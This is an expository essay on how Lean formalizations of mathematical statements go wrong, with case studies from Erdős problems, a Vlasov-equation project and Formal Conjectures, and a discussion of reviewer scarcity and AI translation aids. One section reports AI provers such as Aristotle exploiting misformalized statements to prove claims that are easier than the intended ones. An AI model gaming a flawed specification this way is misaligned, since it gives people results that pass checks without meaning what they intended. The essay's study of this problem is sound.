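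Neither ratio is an error rate, because some statements may have needed several corrections and others may contain mistakes that nobody has found. Still, experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution, so the corrections suggest that expert review misses some errors. In at least 83% of the corrected cases, the original problem was accurate and explicit, and the mistake arose in translation.

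Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who has used AI systems on problems posed by Paul Erdős, described in 2025 the misformalizations he encountered. Yanahama and Sannai sort his examples by type. Some mixed up variables or boundary cases, some left out assumptions that mathematicians take for granted, and some rephrased a problem so freely that it became a different one.

Problem 707 is an example of a boundary mistake. It concerns Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose differences are all distinct. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies because its differences are 1, 2 and 3, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. The differences in a perfect difference set modulo v give every nonzero remainder on division by v exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7, since its differences are 1, 2 and 3 in one direction and 6, 5 and 4 in the other.

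Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some positive v, and he offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, Alexeev and Mixon (2025) showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be extended in this way. They also discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

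The version in Formal Conjectures allowed v to be 0. Two numbers are equal modulo v if they differ by a multiple of v. The only multiple of 0 is 0, so working modulo 0 means working with the ordinary integers. The extended set can then be infinite, which makes the task much easier. For each difference d that is still missing, one can add two numbers x and x + d, chosen so that no other difference repeats. There is always room for another pair. The two claims therefore have opposite answers:

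- Intended claim: every finite Sidon set extends to a perfect difference set modulo some v greater than 0. This is false.
- Formal claim: every finite Sidon set extends to a perfect difference set modulo some v, possibly 0. This is true.

Alexeev and Mixon noticed the mistake while using the statement for their own work. In *Erdos 707*, the Lean forum thread Xu (2025) started, Kim Morrison reassured readers that the two couldn't have proved the wrong theorem by accident, because Formal Conjectures already contained the statement. Thirteen minutes later, Andrew Yang quoted the passage where Alexeev and Mixon said that statement was wrong. Bhavik Mehta then proved the infinite case in Lean, so the formal claim now has a correct proof even though the conjecture it was supposed to express has been disproved.

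Erdős posed the problem in at least 16 papers but didn't always state the same claim. In some of them he required v to have the form p² + p + 1 with p prime. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is a counterexample under that condition but not without it, because the set can be extended modulo 73, which is 8² + 8 + 1. A reviewer has to decide which version the Lean statement should match.

Problem 978 shows how a missing assumption can come from the original text. It asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Take k = 5 and

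f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so f(n) is too. Since 8 is 2³, the answer for this polynomial is no, but the problem wasn't meant to cover such cases. After several attempts to formalize it, people added conditions to the original problem, including one that rules out polynomials like this one. Lean required them to make their assumptions explicit, which led them to improve the informal statement.

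### Why provers tend to find the faulty statements

A mistake that turns a true theorem into a false statement usually does little damage, because nobody can prove the false statement. Benchmarks contain many unproved statements, so their error rates include mistakes that could never lead to a published theorem. But other mistakes make a hard problem easy, and AI systems are good at finding those.

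Suppose a collection contains 1,000 open problems, of which 40 have faulty statements. An AI system tries them all and proves 20 of the faulty ones, because the mistakes made them easy, and 10 of the other 960. Faulty statements then make up only 4% of the collection but two-thirds of what the system proved.

These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in practice. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on their collection. When they inspect the proofs and disproofs it produces, they mostly find misformalizations. The mathematician John Baez writes that Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, exploited a formalization error in Problem 480.

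A mistake in the statement doesn't always spoil the proof. When Alexeev used Aristotle to prove Problem 124, the statement in Formal Conjectures had an unintended extra hypothesis. The proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it.

### Research results that people have examined

The same kinds of mistakes can last longer in a research formalization, because nobody outside the project may read its definitions. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, describes a case from kinetic theory, which studies the average behavior of large numbers of particles. Miller directed Anthropic's Claude Code, which wrote the formalization in Lean.

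The project had to define a solution of the Vlasov equation. The usual definition multiplies the equation by a test function, a smooth function that is zero outside some bounded region, and requires an identity to hold for every such function. The project's first version described smoothness with the symbol ⊤, which had meant "infinitely differentiable" in an older version of Mathlib. In the version the project used, ⊤ meant "analytic", a stricter condition under which a function's values near one point determine it everywhere.

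An analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region must be zero everywhere. The only test function left was therefore the zero function, which turned the identity into 0 = 0. Anything counted as a solution, and Lean still compiled the project. Someone working on the project caught the mistake by reading the definition and running a 30-second check. The correction affected 12 places in the code.

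Another of the project's theorems, `meanFieldLimit`, is correct but easy to misread. It takes a key estimate as a hypothesis in proving that the particles' distribution approaches a solution of the Vlasov equation. Miller says so openly, and another theorem in the project supplies the estimate, but a reader who looked only at the name might take it for a complete proof and not know that the two theorems have to be combined.

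Outsiders have had less time to examine OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, announced on September 8, 2026. The official prize problem has four versions, and a proof of any one would count as a solution. OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most people mean the versions without a force when they refer to the problem. A formal statement can therefore match the official problem and still differ from what readers would expect from a headline.

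*Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI took its formal statement from the Formal Conjectures collection and changed only details such as imports and notation. This is reassuring because OpenAI's agents didn't write the statement to suit their proof. But Problem 707 came from the same collection, so someone still has to compare the statement with the official problem. In a paper dated September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that independent review, which includes checking the Lean statement, was incomplete, although an anonymous commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* assumed that people had already checked the statement carefully. The first two follow-up papers by other researchers took OpenAI's construction as given.

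People confirmed two other results announced in 2026 with Lean proofs of statements that were already in Formal Conjectures. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed. The other was a solution to the Hopf problem, the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a certain kind of geometry based on complex numbers.

There is no comparable evidence for most of OpenAI's 722 October papers, because the Lean code that came with some of them still lacks systematic tests. An error rate from exercises or Erdős problems can't substitute for that evidence, because the papers cover many fields and may introduce many new definitions.

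### Why these rates don't apply to Fermat's Last Theorem

The experts' 28% rejection rate in FormalMATH is for new AI translations, which they were often reading for the first time. It is not the chance that Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong, because experts had already vetted that statement, and other people had built on it, before Anthropic's agents began their proof.

The Fermat statement is also unusually easy to check. Checking the definition of a solution in Miller's project required much more specialized knowledge, including what ⊤ meant in a particular version of Mathlib.

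Miller's mistake shows that using Mathlib's definitions isn't enough to make a statement correct. Mathlib's definition of smoothness was fine, but the project used it according to an outdated meaning. Reviewers who know the library's conventions have checked the theorems in Mathlib itself, but they may not have checked theorems elsewhere that use its definitions. Nobody has measured the error rate for either group, but there is good reason to expect it to be much lower for theorems in Mathlib.

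### What a fair estimate would need

The known mistakes are a poor sample because people usually found them while trying to use a statement or looking into a suspiciously easy proof. A fair estimate would start with a random sample, such as 200 main theorems from papers published with Lean proofs in one year.

The error rate would depend on which statements were sampled. A sample of everything posted online would include the kind of claim the Lean community wrote its guidelines to address, such as a file in which a theorem is named after the Riemann Hypothesis but states something else. Many such amateur claims would raise the error rate without showing how often research papers contain wrong statements.

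For each theorem in the sample, a specialist would write down the paper's intended claim without seeing the Lean code. Another reviewer would explain in plain language what the Lean statement and its definitions mean, without seeing the paper. Neither would know whether a person or an AI system had written the code, or whether anyone had questioned it. A third person would then compare the two accounts and record whether any difference was harmless, as in Axler's exercise, or left the theorem with no content. AI reviewers could repeat the work on the same sample. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample of comparisons to learn whether agents already make fewer mistakes than people.

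If the reviewers found 10 serious mistakes among 200 theorems, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. If they found none among 300, the rate would probably be below 1%. Both estimates assume that the reviewers catch every mistake, which is unlikely. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite trials in which ordinary peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in a manuscript. Planting errors in the Lean sample would allow a correction for missed mistakes. If the reviewers caught 60% of the planted errors, an observed rate of 5% would suggest a true rate of about 8%.

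The results would be most useful if they separated theorems stated in Mathlib's existing vocabulary from those that depend on new definitions. A single average could overstate the risk for a theorem like Fermat's and understate it for one like Hamilton's.

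## Who can read Lean statements and how more people could

Checking a random sample of 200 published theorems would require specialists from every field in the sample who can also read Lean. Few people can do both, and most of those who are easy to find already have other code waiting for their review.

### Counting reviewers

Mathlib's own team is the easiest group to count. The library had 28 maintainers in early 2025, according to Rothgang's *Scaling mathlib* (2025), and 28 in August 2026. It had 650 contributors and 53 reviewers in October 2025, according to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* (2025), and 770 contributors and 60 reviewers in August 2026.

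The Mathlib Initiative, an organization that helps the library grow, estimated that roughly 300 proposed changes were waiting for review, with a median wait of about two weeks (cited in *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026). The Next Web's figure of around 3,000 may include changes that aren't ready for review. The Initiative's *Roadmap* set a target of answering within a week in 90% of review rounds by September 2026.

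Some changes wait far longer than two weeks. On May 13, 2026, the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* included a definition of directed hypergraphs, which are networks where a single arrow can lead from several points to several others. The definition had been in review for 97 days, and the only comments listed were from two bots.

Nobody keeps a register of research mathematicians or of people who have learned Lean. There are probably more than 50,000 research mathematicians, but even with 50,000, there would be more than 800 for each Mathlib reviewer.

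These counts only roughly indicate how many people could audit a statement. A contributor may have corrected just one line of documentation, while people who read Lean well but have never contributed aren't counted. Counting everyone who uses Lean would include too many people, such as programmers who verify software and may know little advanced mathematics. The number of contributors can also be unclear. Levinson (2024), in *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, thought the official figure of around 300 seemed low and wondered whether it covered only the current version of the library.

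### A short statement read aloud

This theorem has a familiar meaning and contains most of what trips up a mathematician who is new to Lean:

```
theorem div_small {u : ℕ → ℝ} (hu : ∃ C, ∀ n, |u n| ≤ C) :
    ∀ ε > 0, ∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N, |u n / n| < ε
```

Read aloud, the statement is: "Let u be a sequence of real numbers. Suppose there is a C such that, for every n, the absolute value of u(n) is at most C. Then for every ε greater than 0 there is an N such that, for every n from N onwards, the absolute value of u(n)/n is less than ε." In short, if a sequence stays within fixed bounds, dividing its nth term by n gives a sequence that tends to zero.

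Here is the same statement piece by piece:

- `{u : ℕ → ℝ}` introduces u, which assigns a real number to each natural number. The curly brackets don't denote a set. They tell Lean to work out u from the context when someone uses the theorem. The theorem covers every such u, although there is no ∀ in front of it.
- `hu` is not a quantity. It is a label for the hypothesis after the colon.
- `u n` means u(n), not u times n.
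- `∀ ε > 0` doesn't specify what kind of number ε is. Lean infers that it is real from the comparison at the end of the line.
- `u n / n` divides a real number by a natural number. Lean first converts n to a real number, a step called a coercion, and displays the result as `↑n`. When n is 0 the quotient is a junk value, which does no harm here because the claim is about large n.

The order of the quantifiers matters in both lines. In the hypothesis, `∃ C, ∀ n` means that one C works for every n. With `∀ n, ∃ C`, C could change with n, and every sequence would satisfy the hypothesis. The theorem would then be false, because u(n) = n gives n/n = 1, so the kernel would reject any proof.

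A similar slip in the conclusion is more dangerous. If `∃ N, ∀ n ≥ N` became `∀ N, ∃ n ≥ N`, the theorem would mean only that the quotient is small infinitely often, not that it eventually stays small. This weaker statement is still true, so the kernel would accept a proof of it.

The position of the arrow can also change the meaning. Suppose the author had multiplied u(n) by 1/n instead of dividing by n. In `1 / ↑n`, Lean converts n before dividing, and the result is the ordinary fraction. In `↑(1 / n)`, Lean divides natural numbers before converting, and the result is 0 whenever n is at least 2. Those products would all be 0, so the theorem would hold for every sequence, bounded or not. A reader of the source file may not see an arrow, since Lean often inserts the conversion itself. Lean's editor shows the expanded statement, but the reader has to know to look there.

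Another proposal in the Lean community's May queue depended on the same distinction. It concerned the average of n copies of a value, which should equal that value. In arithmetic modulo 5, 5 counts as 0, so averaging five copies means dividing by zero. The condition `n ≠ 0` doesn't exclude this case, because the natural number 5 isn't zero. The contributor used `(n : R) ≠ 0`, which converts n to the number system R before comparing it with zero.

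### Knowing Lean and knowing the subject

The theorem about bounded sequences needs only first-year analysis. Most research statements need more, and Garg's definition of Thompson sampling is a good example. In Thompson sampling, a person who is unsure how good each option is draws one random guess about all of them, weighted by how plausible it is, and picks the option that looks best under that guess. With shorter names and without the preliminaries, the core of Garg's definition is:

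```
∃ pick : (V → ℝ) → V,
  (∀ scores v, scores v ≤ scores (pick scores)) ∧
  policy = belief.bind (fun scores => PMF.pure (pick scores))
```

Here V is the set of options, and `scores` gives each option a number. The second line requires `pick` to choose an option with the highest score. The third requires `policy` to give the probability of choosing each option when you draw scores from `belief` and apply `pick`. So far this is Thompson sampling.

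Two details of the definition are worth questioning. The preliminaries declare that `belief` is a `PMF`, or probability mass function, which assigns probabilities to individual outcomes so that they add up to 1. People who use Thompson sampling often describe their beliefs with a smooth curve over all success rates between 0 and 1. Such a curve gives every individual rate probability zero, so no `PMF` can represent it. The definition also makes `pick` a fixed function. If two options are both certain to score 1, `pick` has to choose the same one every time, so breaking the tie with a coin toss would not satisfy the definition.

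Neither detail is necessarily a mistake, because the papers in Garg's library may not need continuous belief distributions or random tie-breaking. But a reviewer would notice the first restriction only if they knew what `PMF` means in Mathlib, and would realize that it could matter only if they knew how people use Thompson sampling. Garg knows the subject but doesn't read Lean, while a Lean expert from another field could explain every symbol without realizing that the restriction could matter.

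Anyone who reads Lean can see that the definition of a directed hypergraph allows an arrow with no vertices at either end, but a specialist in combinatorics has to decide whether it should. The contributor considered this case and gave a separate name to hypergraphs in which every arrow has at least one vertex at each end.

Only people who can read Lean and know the relevant specialty can audit a specialized theorem. If 1,000 people read Lean fluently and one in 100 of them works in the specialty, ten people can do the audit, and some of them may have written the code. The number also varies by field. Of the 28 people on the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, nine trained or work in number theory or algebraic geometry, and two have doctorates in dynamical systems. None of the biographies mentions partial differential equations, the field of both Miller's Vlasov project and the Navier–Stokes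 problem, although some maintainers may know it well.

### Learning to read Lean

Many mathematicians first encounter Lean in the Natural Number Game, a browser game that Buzzard created with Mohammad Pedramfar. Players start with zero and the operation that gives the next number, and prove facts such as a + b = b + a. Buzzard also teaches Lean to students at Imperial College London, and other universities have similar courses.

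These are good ways to learn the notation, but they give little practice in deciding whether a proved statement is correct, which is what an auditor has to do. In the game, players are given correct statements to prove. Nobody seems to have tested whether players or students become better at noticing incorrect statements.

Mathlib's review process comes closer to teaching that skill. Every contribution needs a review, and *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews as a way to teach newcomers good practice and keep the library coherent. Anyone may comment on a proposed change, including newcomers. Experienced members can join the reviewers' group, whose approval alerts a maintainer to make the final decision. Rothgang found that reviewers had approved 1,659 of 4,986 accepted changes, about a third, in this way. This process shares some of the work beyond the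 maintainers, but newcomers still learn from comments by the same few people, whose time is already short.

Lean can also be made to look more like ordinary writing. A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a language such as English or French in which every permitted sentence has exactly one formal meaning. Patrick Massot, a Mathlib maintainer, developed one for teaching, so that his students can write Lean proofs in stock phrases that they could also use on paper. If authors wrote statements this way, readers could read the same text that Lean processes instead of trusting a separate translation.

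A controlled language would help readers with Lean's brackets and arrows, but much less with definitions. A reader of "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" cannot tell from that sentence whether the project's definition of "prime" includes 1.

### Blueprints and documentation

Large Lean projects often have a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose whose definitions and theorems link to the corresponding Lean code. A program called leanblueprint, also by Massot, draws a graph of how the results depend on one another, which teams use to track what they still have to prove. Yanahama and Sannai also describe LeanArchitect, a newer tool that takes this information from the Lean code, so the prose and code are less likely to become inconsistent.

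A blueprint links a claim in prose to its Lean code, so readers don't have to search for it. Software can confirm that the linked theorem exists and has a proof, but readers still have to compare the theorem with the prose, because the link is only the author's assertion that they match.

Mathlib's online documentation is generated from the code, and readers can click on an unfamiliar word such as `IsSquare` to see its definition, then on any unfamiliar words in that definition. This works well for readers who suspect that a word has an unusual meaning, but not for those who think they already know it, because they have no reason to click.

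Automatic warnings can help such readers. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype, the papercut linter, which flags subtraction on the natural numbers unless the surrounding code contains an assumption that makes it safe. Any project that uses Mathlib can adopt its linters. With such a warning, readers don't need to know that 5 − 10 is 0 in Lean, but each warning covers only a mistake that somebody has anticipated.

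### EconCSLib's review dashboard

For each definition or theorem in a paper, Garg's dashboard places the original text beside the Lean statement. It also shows an AI translation of the Lean code back into mathematical prose and an AI verdict on whether the two versions match. The person then records whether they agree.

The library stores each decision with the reviewer's name, the time and a fingerprint of the Lean statement. If someone edits the statement, the fingerprint no longer matches, so nobody can mistake the old approval for approval of the new version.

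This is a sensible design, but people have reviewed only 10 of the 865 statements from the 24 papers. All 10 belong to one paper, which Garg co-wrote, and the record for that paper marks two statements as uncertain. He co-wrote 16 of the 24 papers, so lack of subject knowledge can't be the main obstacle to review. He expects most users of the library won't know enough Lean to check the translations and won't want to spend the time.

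A separate project by Xiaohui Bei and colleagues, also called EconCSLib, takes the opposite approach. A person who knows both Lean and the economics writes the main definitions and statements, and AI systems help with the proofs. Garg describes the choice between the two projects as a trade-off between speed and human curation. The Bei project is slower, and it relies on people with both kinds of knowledge, who are scarce.

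### Translating Lean back into English

An AI-written translation is the easiest aid for someone who can't read Lean, but the reader has to trust the translator. Garg tries to reduce the risk by keeping information from the AI systems. One translates the Lean statement into prose without seeing the paper, so it can't copy the paper's claims, and another compares that prose with the original. He warns that both may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the Lean code, because they all run on the same underlying AI product. Checking statements one at a time also missed cases where a term's meaning changed between statements, so he added an audit of each whole paper.

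An accurate translation can still mislead. A line-by-line translation of the faulty Goldbach theorem would not mention that the project counts 1 as a prime. A more useful translation would spell out the project's definition of a prime, but spelling out every definition could make the translation as long as the code.

AI verdicts on Lean code may also be unreliable. Xie and colleagues showed AI systems 1,000 versions of proposed changes to Mathlib, all of which compiled. Mathlib had accepted half of them, and the rest were either revised later or never accepted. A system that approved everything would have been right about all of the accepted versions and none of the others. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, correctly approved 92% of the accepted versions but recognized only 12% of the others as not ready, even with automated warnings and the contributor's description.

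Many of the versions that weren't ready probably needed a better name or a more general theorem rather than a different meaning, so the test doesn't measure how often AI systems misread statements. Newer models may also do better. The test still shows that approval from an AI reviewer can carry very little information.

Some projects plan to rely on AI reviewers or on no reviewers at all. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, runs Tau Ceti, a project in which mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers judge every submission. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal by the Mathlib maintainers Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library that would accept AI-generated mathematics after automated checks alone. The library would spare Mathlib's reviewers extra work, but anyone who used one of its theorems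 would have to check the theorem's statement themselves.

### Relying on an AI-written proof

In 2026, a researcher who studies hidden variables, which explain why different pieces of data are related, spent about a month getting AI systems to prove a conjecture in Lean. An earlier paper proof had failed after other people found an invalid step. The conjecture is roughly that if a hidden variable with some randomness explains two pieces of data well, then another one computed directly from the data does almost as well, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the first one's. The multiple was 9 in the paper proof and 1,771 in the Lean proof.

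A researcher published an AI-written Lean proof of a conjecture without a prose version, because the argument was too ugly to present. One reader warned that AI systems sometimes prove something other than the intended claim. Another had already written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand, without seeing the published one. That reader used the AI-written proof, with a little extra code, to prove the handwritten statement, and then ran a comparator. After that, the reader did not need to trust anything an AI system had written.

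In a follow-up, someone else used AI systems to extend the result to any number of pieces of data, read the formal statements and definitions, and was happy with them. Then another reader asked how the theorem measured error, and while answering, the person realized that the theorem was about the wrong kind of hidden variable. They had meant one that can be recovered from any single piece of data, but the Lean statement described one that can be recovered when any single piece is missing. These conditions are the same for two pieces of data, since removing one leaves one, but they differ for three or more.

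This person knew the subject and had read the statement, but missed the mistake until a stranger asked an ordinary question about it. The independent handwritten statement gave much stronger protection, but required a reader who could write Lean.

### Could people who aren't experts catch planted errors?

An experiment with planted errors, like the one proposed for testing review sets, could also measure how much of this work needs the rare people who know both Lean and the subject. Researchers would recruit four groups: specialists who don't know Lean, Lean users from other fields, people who know both Lean and the subject, and mathematicians who know neither. Participants would judge whether a formal statement matches a claim written in ordinary prose.

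Half the statements would contain a planted error. Some errors should involve Lean's conventions, such as a misplaced arrow. Others should involve logic, such as quantifiers in the wrong order. The rest should involve the subject itself, such as a definition that leaves out an important case. The researchers would need to report results for each kind of error separately, because a single score could hide that each group misses a different kind.

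They would also randomly assign participants to see only the code, to have an hour's lesson in reading Lean first, or to get an AI-written translation. A few translations should silently correct the planted error, as a helpful translator might. If participants with translations became more confident without catching more errors, the translations would be harmful.

About 80 independent judgments per group would usually be enough to distinguish a group that catches 60% of the errors from one that catches 80%. In practice, the researchers would need more, because judgments by the same person aren't independent.

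If specialists with an hour's lesson in Lean did nearly as well as people who know both Lean and the field, almost any mathematician could audit theorems in their own field. If specialists caught only the errors about the subject and Lean users caught only the errors about Lean, one of each might replace the rare expert who knows both. The researchers could test that by having some specialists and Lean users work through the statements together.

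## Formal Abstracts and other public collections of statements

When a specialist and a Lean user have worked through a formal statement together, other readers shouldn't have to repeat the work. If the two publish the statement where anyone can inspect and correct it, everyone who later proves it can start from the same text. Mathlib already has public statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis. Thomas Hales proposed doing the same for every published paper, years before AI systems could write long proofs.

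### Hales's plan for every paper

Hales knew how much work a full formalization takes, because he had led the one that finally confirmed his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales, in *Formal Abstracts*, the slides for a 2018 talk, reported that it had uncovered and corrected hundreds of errors in the proof. He thought it unreasonable to ask other mathematicians to formalize all their proofs with the technology of the time, but he did think a service could do three things for each paper:

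- state its main theorems in a language that both people and machines can read;
- link each term in those theorems to a precise definition;
- ground every statement and definition in a foundational system for mathematics.

Thomas Hales started the Formal Abstracts project in 2017. A formal abstract, or "fabstract", states a paper's main definitions, constructions, theorems and conjectures in code, without the proofs. Hales wanted to help people search the literature, provide training data for machine learning systems, and eventually build a "Google Earth for mathematics", rather than to check AI-written proofs.

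In *Formal Abstracts*, a talk he gave before he had worked on the project himself, van Doorn (2018) said it was so far "vaporware" and described the plan. Mathematicians would submit statements through a web page that required no training in Lean's logic. A support team in Hanoi would turn the submissions into polished code, editors would manage them, and referees would review them.

Formalizing a theorem's statement can take a lot of work even without the proof. Hales showed a poster by Kenny Lau, who had formalized the statement of one theorem from the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect number theory with other fields. The theorem is three lines long, but Lau's repository then had 3,102 lines, mostly to define the theorem's terms. Hales also asked how hard it would be to state the main theorems of mathematicians who might win that year's Fields Medals. Maryna Viazovska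 had proved that no packing of equal balls in eight-dimensional space is denser than one called E8. Stating that takes few definitions, but formalizing Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces took thousands.

### Stating the classification of finite simple groups

As a first challenge, the team stated one of the largest theorems in mathematics, which gives a complete list of the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of rearranging a deck of cards. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Otto Hölder asked for a complete list in 1892. Mathematicians announced in 2004 that they had finished the proof, and two of them filled a minor gap in 2008.

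Nobody had to formalize any of that proof to state the result in code, as van Doorn (2019) showed in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*. With shorter names, the team's statement, in an older version of Lean, looks like this:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P

theorem classification {G : Group} (hfin : finite G) (hsimple : simple G) :
    prime_cyclic G ∨ alternating G ∨ lie_type G ∨ sporadic G :=
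omitted
```

The hypotheses are that G is finite and simple, and the conclusion is that G belongs to one of four families. The cyclic groups of prime order behave like the rotations of a clock with a prime number of hours. Each alternating group consists of half the rearrangements of five or more objects. The groups of Lie type come from matrices and related algebraic constructions. The 26 sporadic groups fit none of these patterns.

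The first line of the code declares an axiom that proves any proposition. Like `sorry`, it leaves Lean to check only whether the statement is well formed.

The short statement depends on a long chain of definitions. To define a group of Lie type, the team needed a good deal of algebraic geometry and a structure with 14 components. They built five of the sporadic groups from arrangements of finite sets called Steiner systems, seven from the Leech lattice, and eight from the Monster, the largest sporadic group. They defined most of the other six by explicit lists of generators and rules.

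The Leech lattice is a regular grid of points in 24-dimensional space. Instead of constructing it, the team described it. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```
theorem leech_exists : ∃ L : lattice 24,
    even L ∧ unimodular L ∧ (∀ v ∈ L, v ≠ 0 → 4 ≤ norm_sq v) :=
omitted

noncomputable def Λ_24 := classical.some leech_exists
```

The claim is that some lattice has three properties: the squared distance from the origin to every point is an even number, the lattice has on average one point per unit of volume, and every point other than the origin has a squared distance of at least 4. The last line uses the axiom of choice to pick a lattice with these properties and names it `Λ_24`. This is safe because only one lattice has all three properties, if we ignore rotations and reflections.

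Van Doorn warned that authors who define things this way can accidentally require too little or too much. If someone forgot the condition about distances below 4, then 24 lattices would qualify, and `Λ_24` could be any of them. The groups built from it might have nothing to do with the sporadic groups. If someone typed 6 instead of 4, no lattice would qualify, and the file would name an object that doesn't exist. Lean would accept both versions, because `omitted` proves the existence claim either way.

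### Objections to leaving out the proofs

Van Doorn himself listed the main difficulties in 2018. One is that "definition building cannot take place without theorem proving". A mathematician who defines the Leech lattice by its properties has to know that such a lattice exists. Textbooks also define some concepts as "any of the following equivalent conditions", which makes sense only after someone has proved them equivalent. The team got around this by assuming the missing facts. That is reasonable if mathematicians have already proved them on paper, but it doesn't protect against copying a condition wrongly.

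Freek Wiedijk, who studies proof assistants, also worried about assuming unproved results. Urban (2018), in *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?*, quotes in full an email in which Wiedijk responded to a suggestion that people could add well-known results to a formalization as axioms. In his experience, it is very hard to get such statements fully correct without formalizing the whole proof. A formalization produces a single bit of information, "yes, this is correct", and he thought that an unproved assumption taints that bit and leaves little of value. He noted that Hales's project was close to what he was criticizing.

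There is a good reply to part of this, which is to name a statement without claiming that it's true. Morrison (2025) asked the contributors to a later collection to do so, with this example:

```
def MyLovelyTheorem_statement : Prop := 1 + 2 = 5
```

The proposition is false, but naming it doesn't assert that it is true. Anyone who wants to use it has to state it as a hypothesis, where readers can see it. Mathlib's `FermatLastTheorem` works the same way. This prevents a false entry from undermining later proofs, but someone could still prove an entry that doesn't mean what its readers think.

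A harder objection to answer is that a definition stays untested until somebody uses it in a proof. Van Doorn called this difficulty well known among people who formalize mathematics, and gave the example of a definition in the Kepler project that took nearly 40 revisions to get right. In response, he wrote "Do Formal Abstracts anyway" on his slide.

Proving the classification theorem is a good test of the definition of "group of Lie type", but it can't catch every mistake. If the definition were too narrow and left some groups out, the theorem would be false, and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck on the missing groups. If the definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and if every group counted as being of Lie type, a one-line proof would be enough. To catch that mistake, someone would have to prove the converse, that the groups on the list are simple. In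 general, proving that something meets a definition can reveal that the definition is too narrow, and proving something from the definition can reveal that it is too broad, but a formal abstract includes neither kind of proof.

Van Doorn saw an advantage in omitting proofs. People who write formal proofs spend much of their time choosing the most convenient of several equivalent definitions, but a project without proofs can use whichever definition is closest to the paper. He concluded that large libraries of research mathematics seemed feasible without proofs, although someone would have to refine their definitions before a library with proofs could use them.

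### What became of Formal Abstracts

In the February 2021 Lean forum thread *is formal abstracts maintained*, Huỳnh (2021) observed that the Formal Abstracts project seemed inactive but that people often mentioned it. Kevin Buzzard replied that Hales wanted the database to use controlled natural language and had been thinking hard about it. *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking* (Hales 2019) had already proposed such a language for Lean. According to its website, the project is in a design phase and is not seeking contributions. It did not produce a service that covers every published paper.

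Buzzard added that Mathlib's contributors were meanwhile formalizing the definitions needed to state modern theorems. His account of that work supports the objection about untested definitions. The definition of a scheme had taken several years of thought and several wrong turns, most of them his own. Wikipedia listed 11 definitions of a discrete valuation ring, a type of number system, and he had to choose one that was convenient to use in Lean.

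Mathlib had also tried a small version of Hales's idea. A contributor had worked out how Lean should handle paracompact spaces, a class of topological spaces, but had no time to write the proofs, so he left the definition and the unproved statements in a "roadmap" directory. Another contributor later worked from them successfully. Otherwise, few people used the directory, and Rob Lewis, who also worked on Mathlib, said he had been tempted to delete it because nobody had touched it for a year.

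### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind released *Formal Conjectures* in May 2025. It has achieved much of what Hales wanted, though for problem lists rather than all published papers. Most of its statements come from Erdős's problems, Wikipedia, and an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Six outside experts, including Buzzard and van Doorn, audited the original set before its release.

AI tools now help write most submissions. Expert reviewers must approve each one, and they use language models to compare the code with its source.

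The collection also has an answer to the objection that nobody tests its definitions. Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* lets people add definitions that Mathlib lacks but asks for basic tests of them. The collection contains 2,144 tests and 608 other basic facts about its definitions, and about 98% of these have proofs. One mistake that contributors corrected shows what a test can do. They had defined a polynomial with odd coefficients like this:

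```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The polynomial x + 1 ought to meet a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, since both of its coefficients are 1. But Lean also gives it a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the original definition for this reason, so any theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the problem immediately. The corrected definition covers only powers up to the polynomial's degree.

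Tests like this take much less work than full proofs, but they cover only the cases someone thought to test. A complete proof checks a statement more thoroughly, but only 42% of the solved research problems in the collection have a known formal proof. Another collection, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, encourages people to formalize solutions to its olympiad problems specifically to check that the statements are correct.

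Hales left proofs out of Formal Abstracts because they took too much human time. AI provers have changed this since 2018, and AlphaProof can now attempt proofs across the whole collection.

Anyone can report a mistake in the *Formal Conjectures* repository or submit a correction. The maintainers also pass corrections on to the original sources, such as the Erdős Problems website. Researchers use the repository's numbered releases to compare AI systems. To keep these comparisons fair, the maintainers never correct an existing release and fix mistakes only in the next one.

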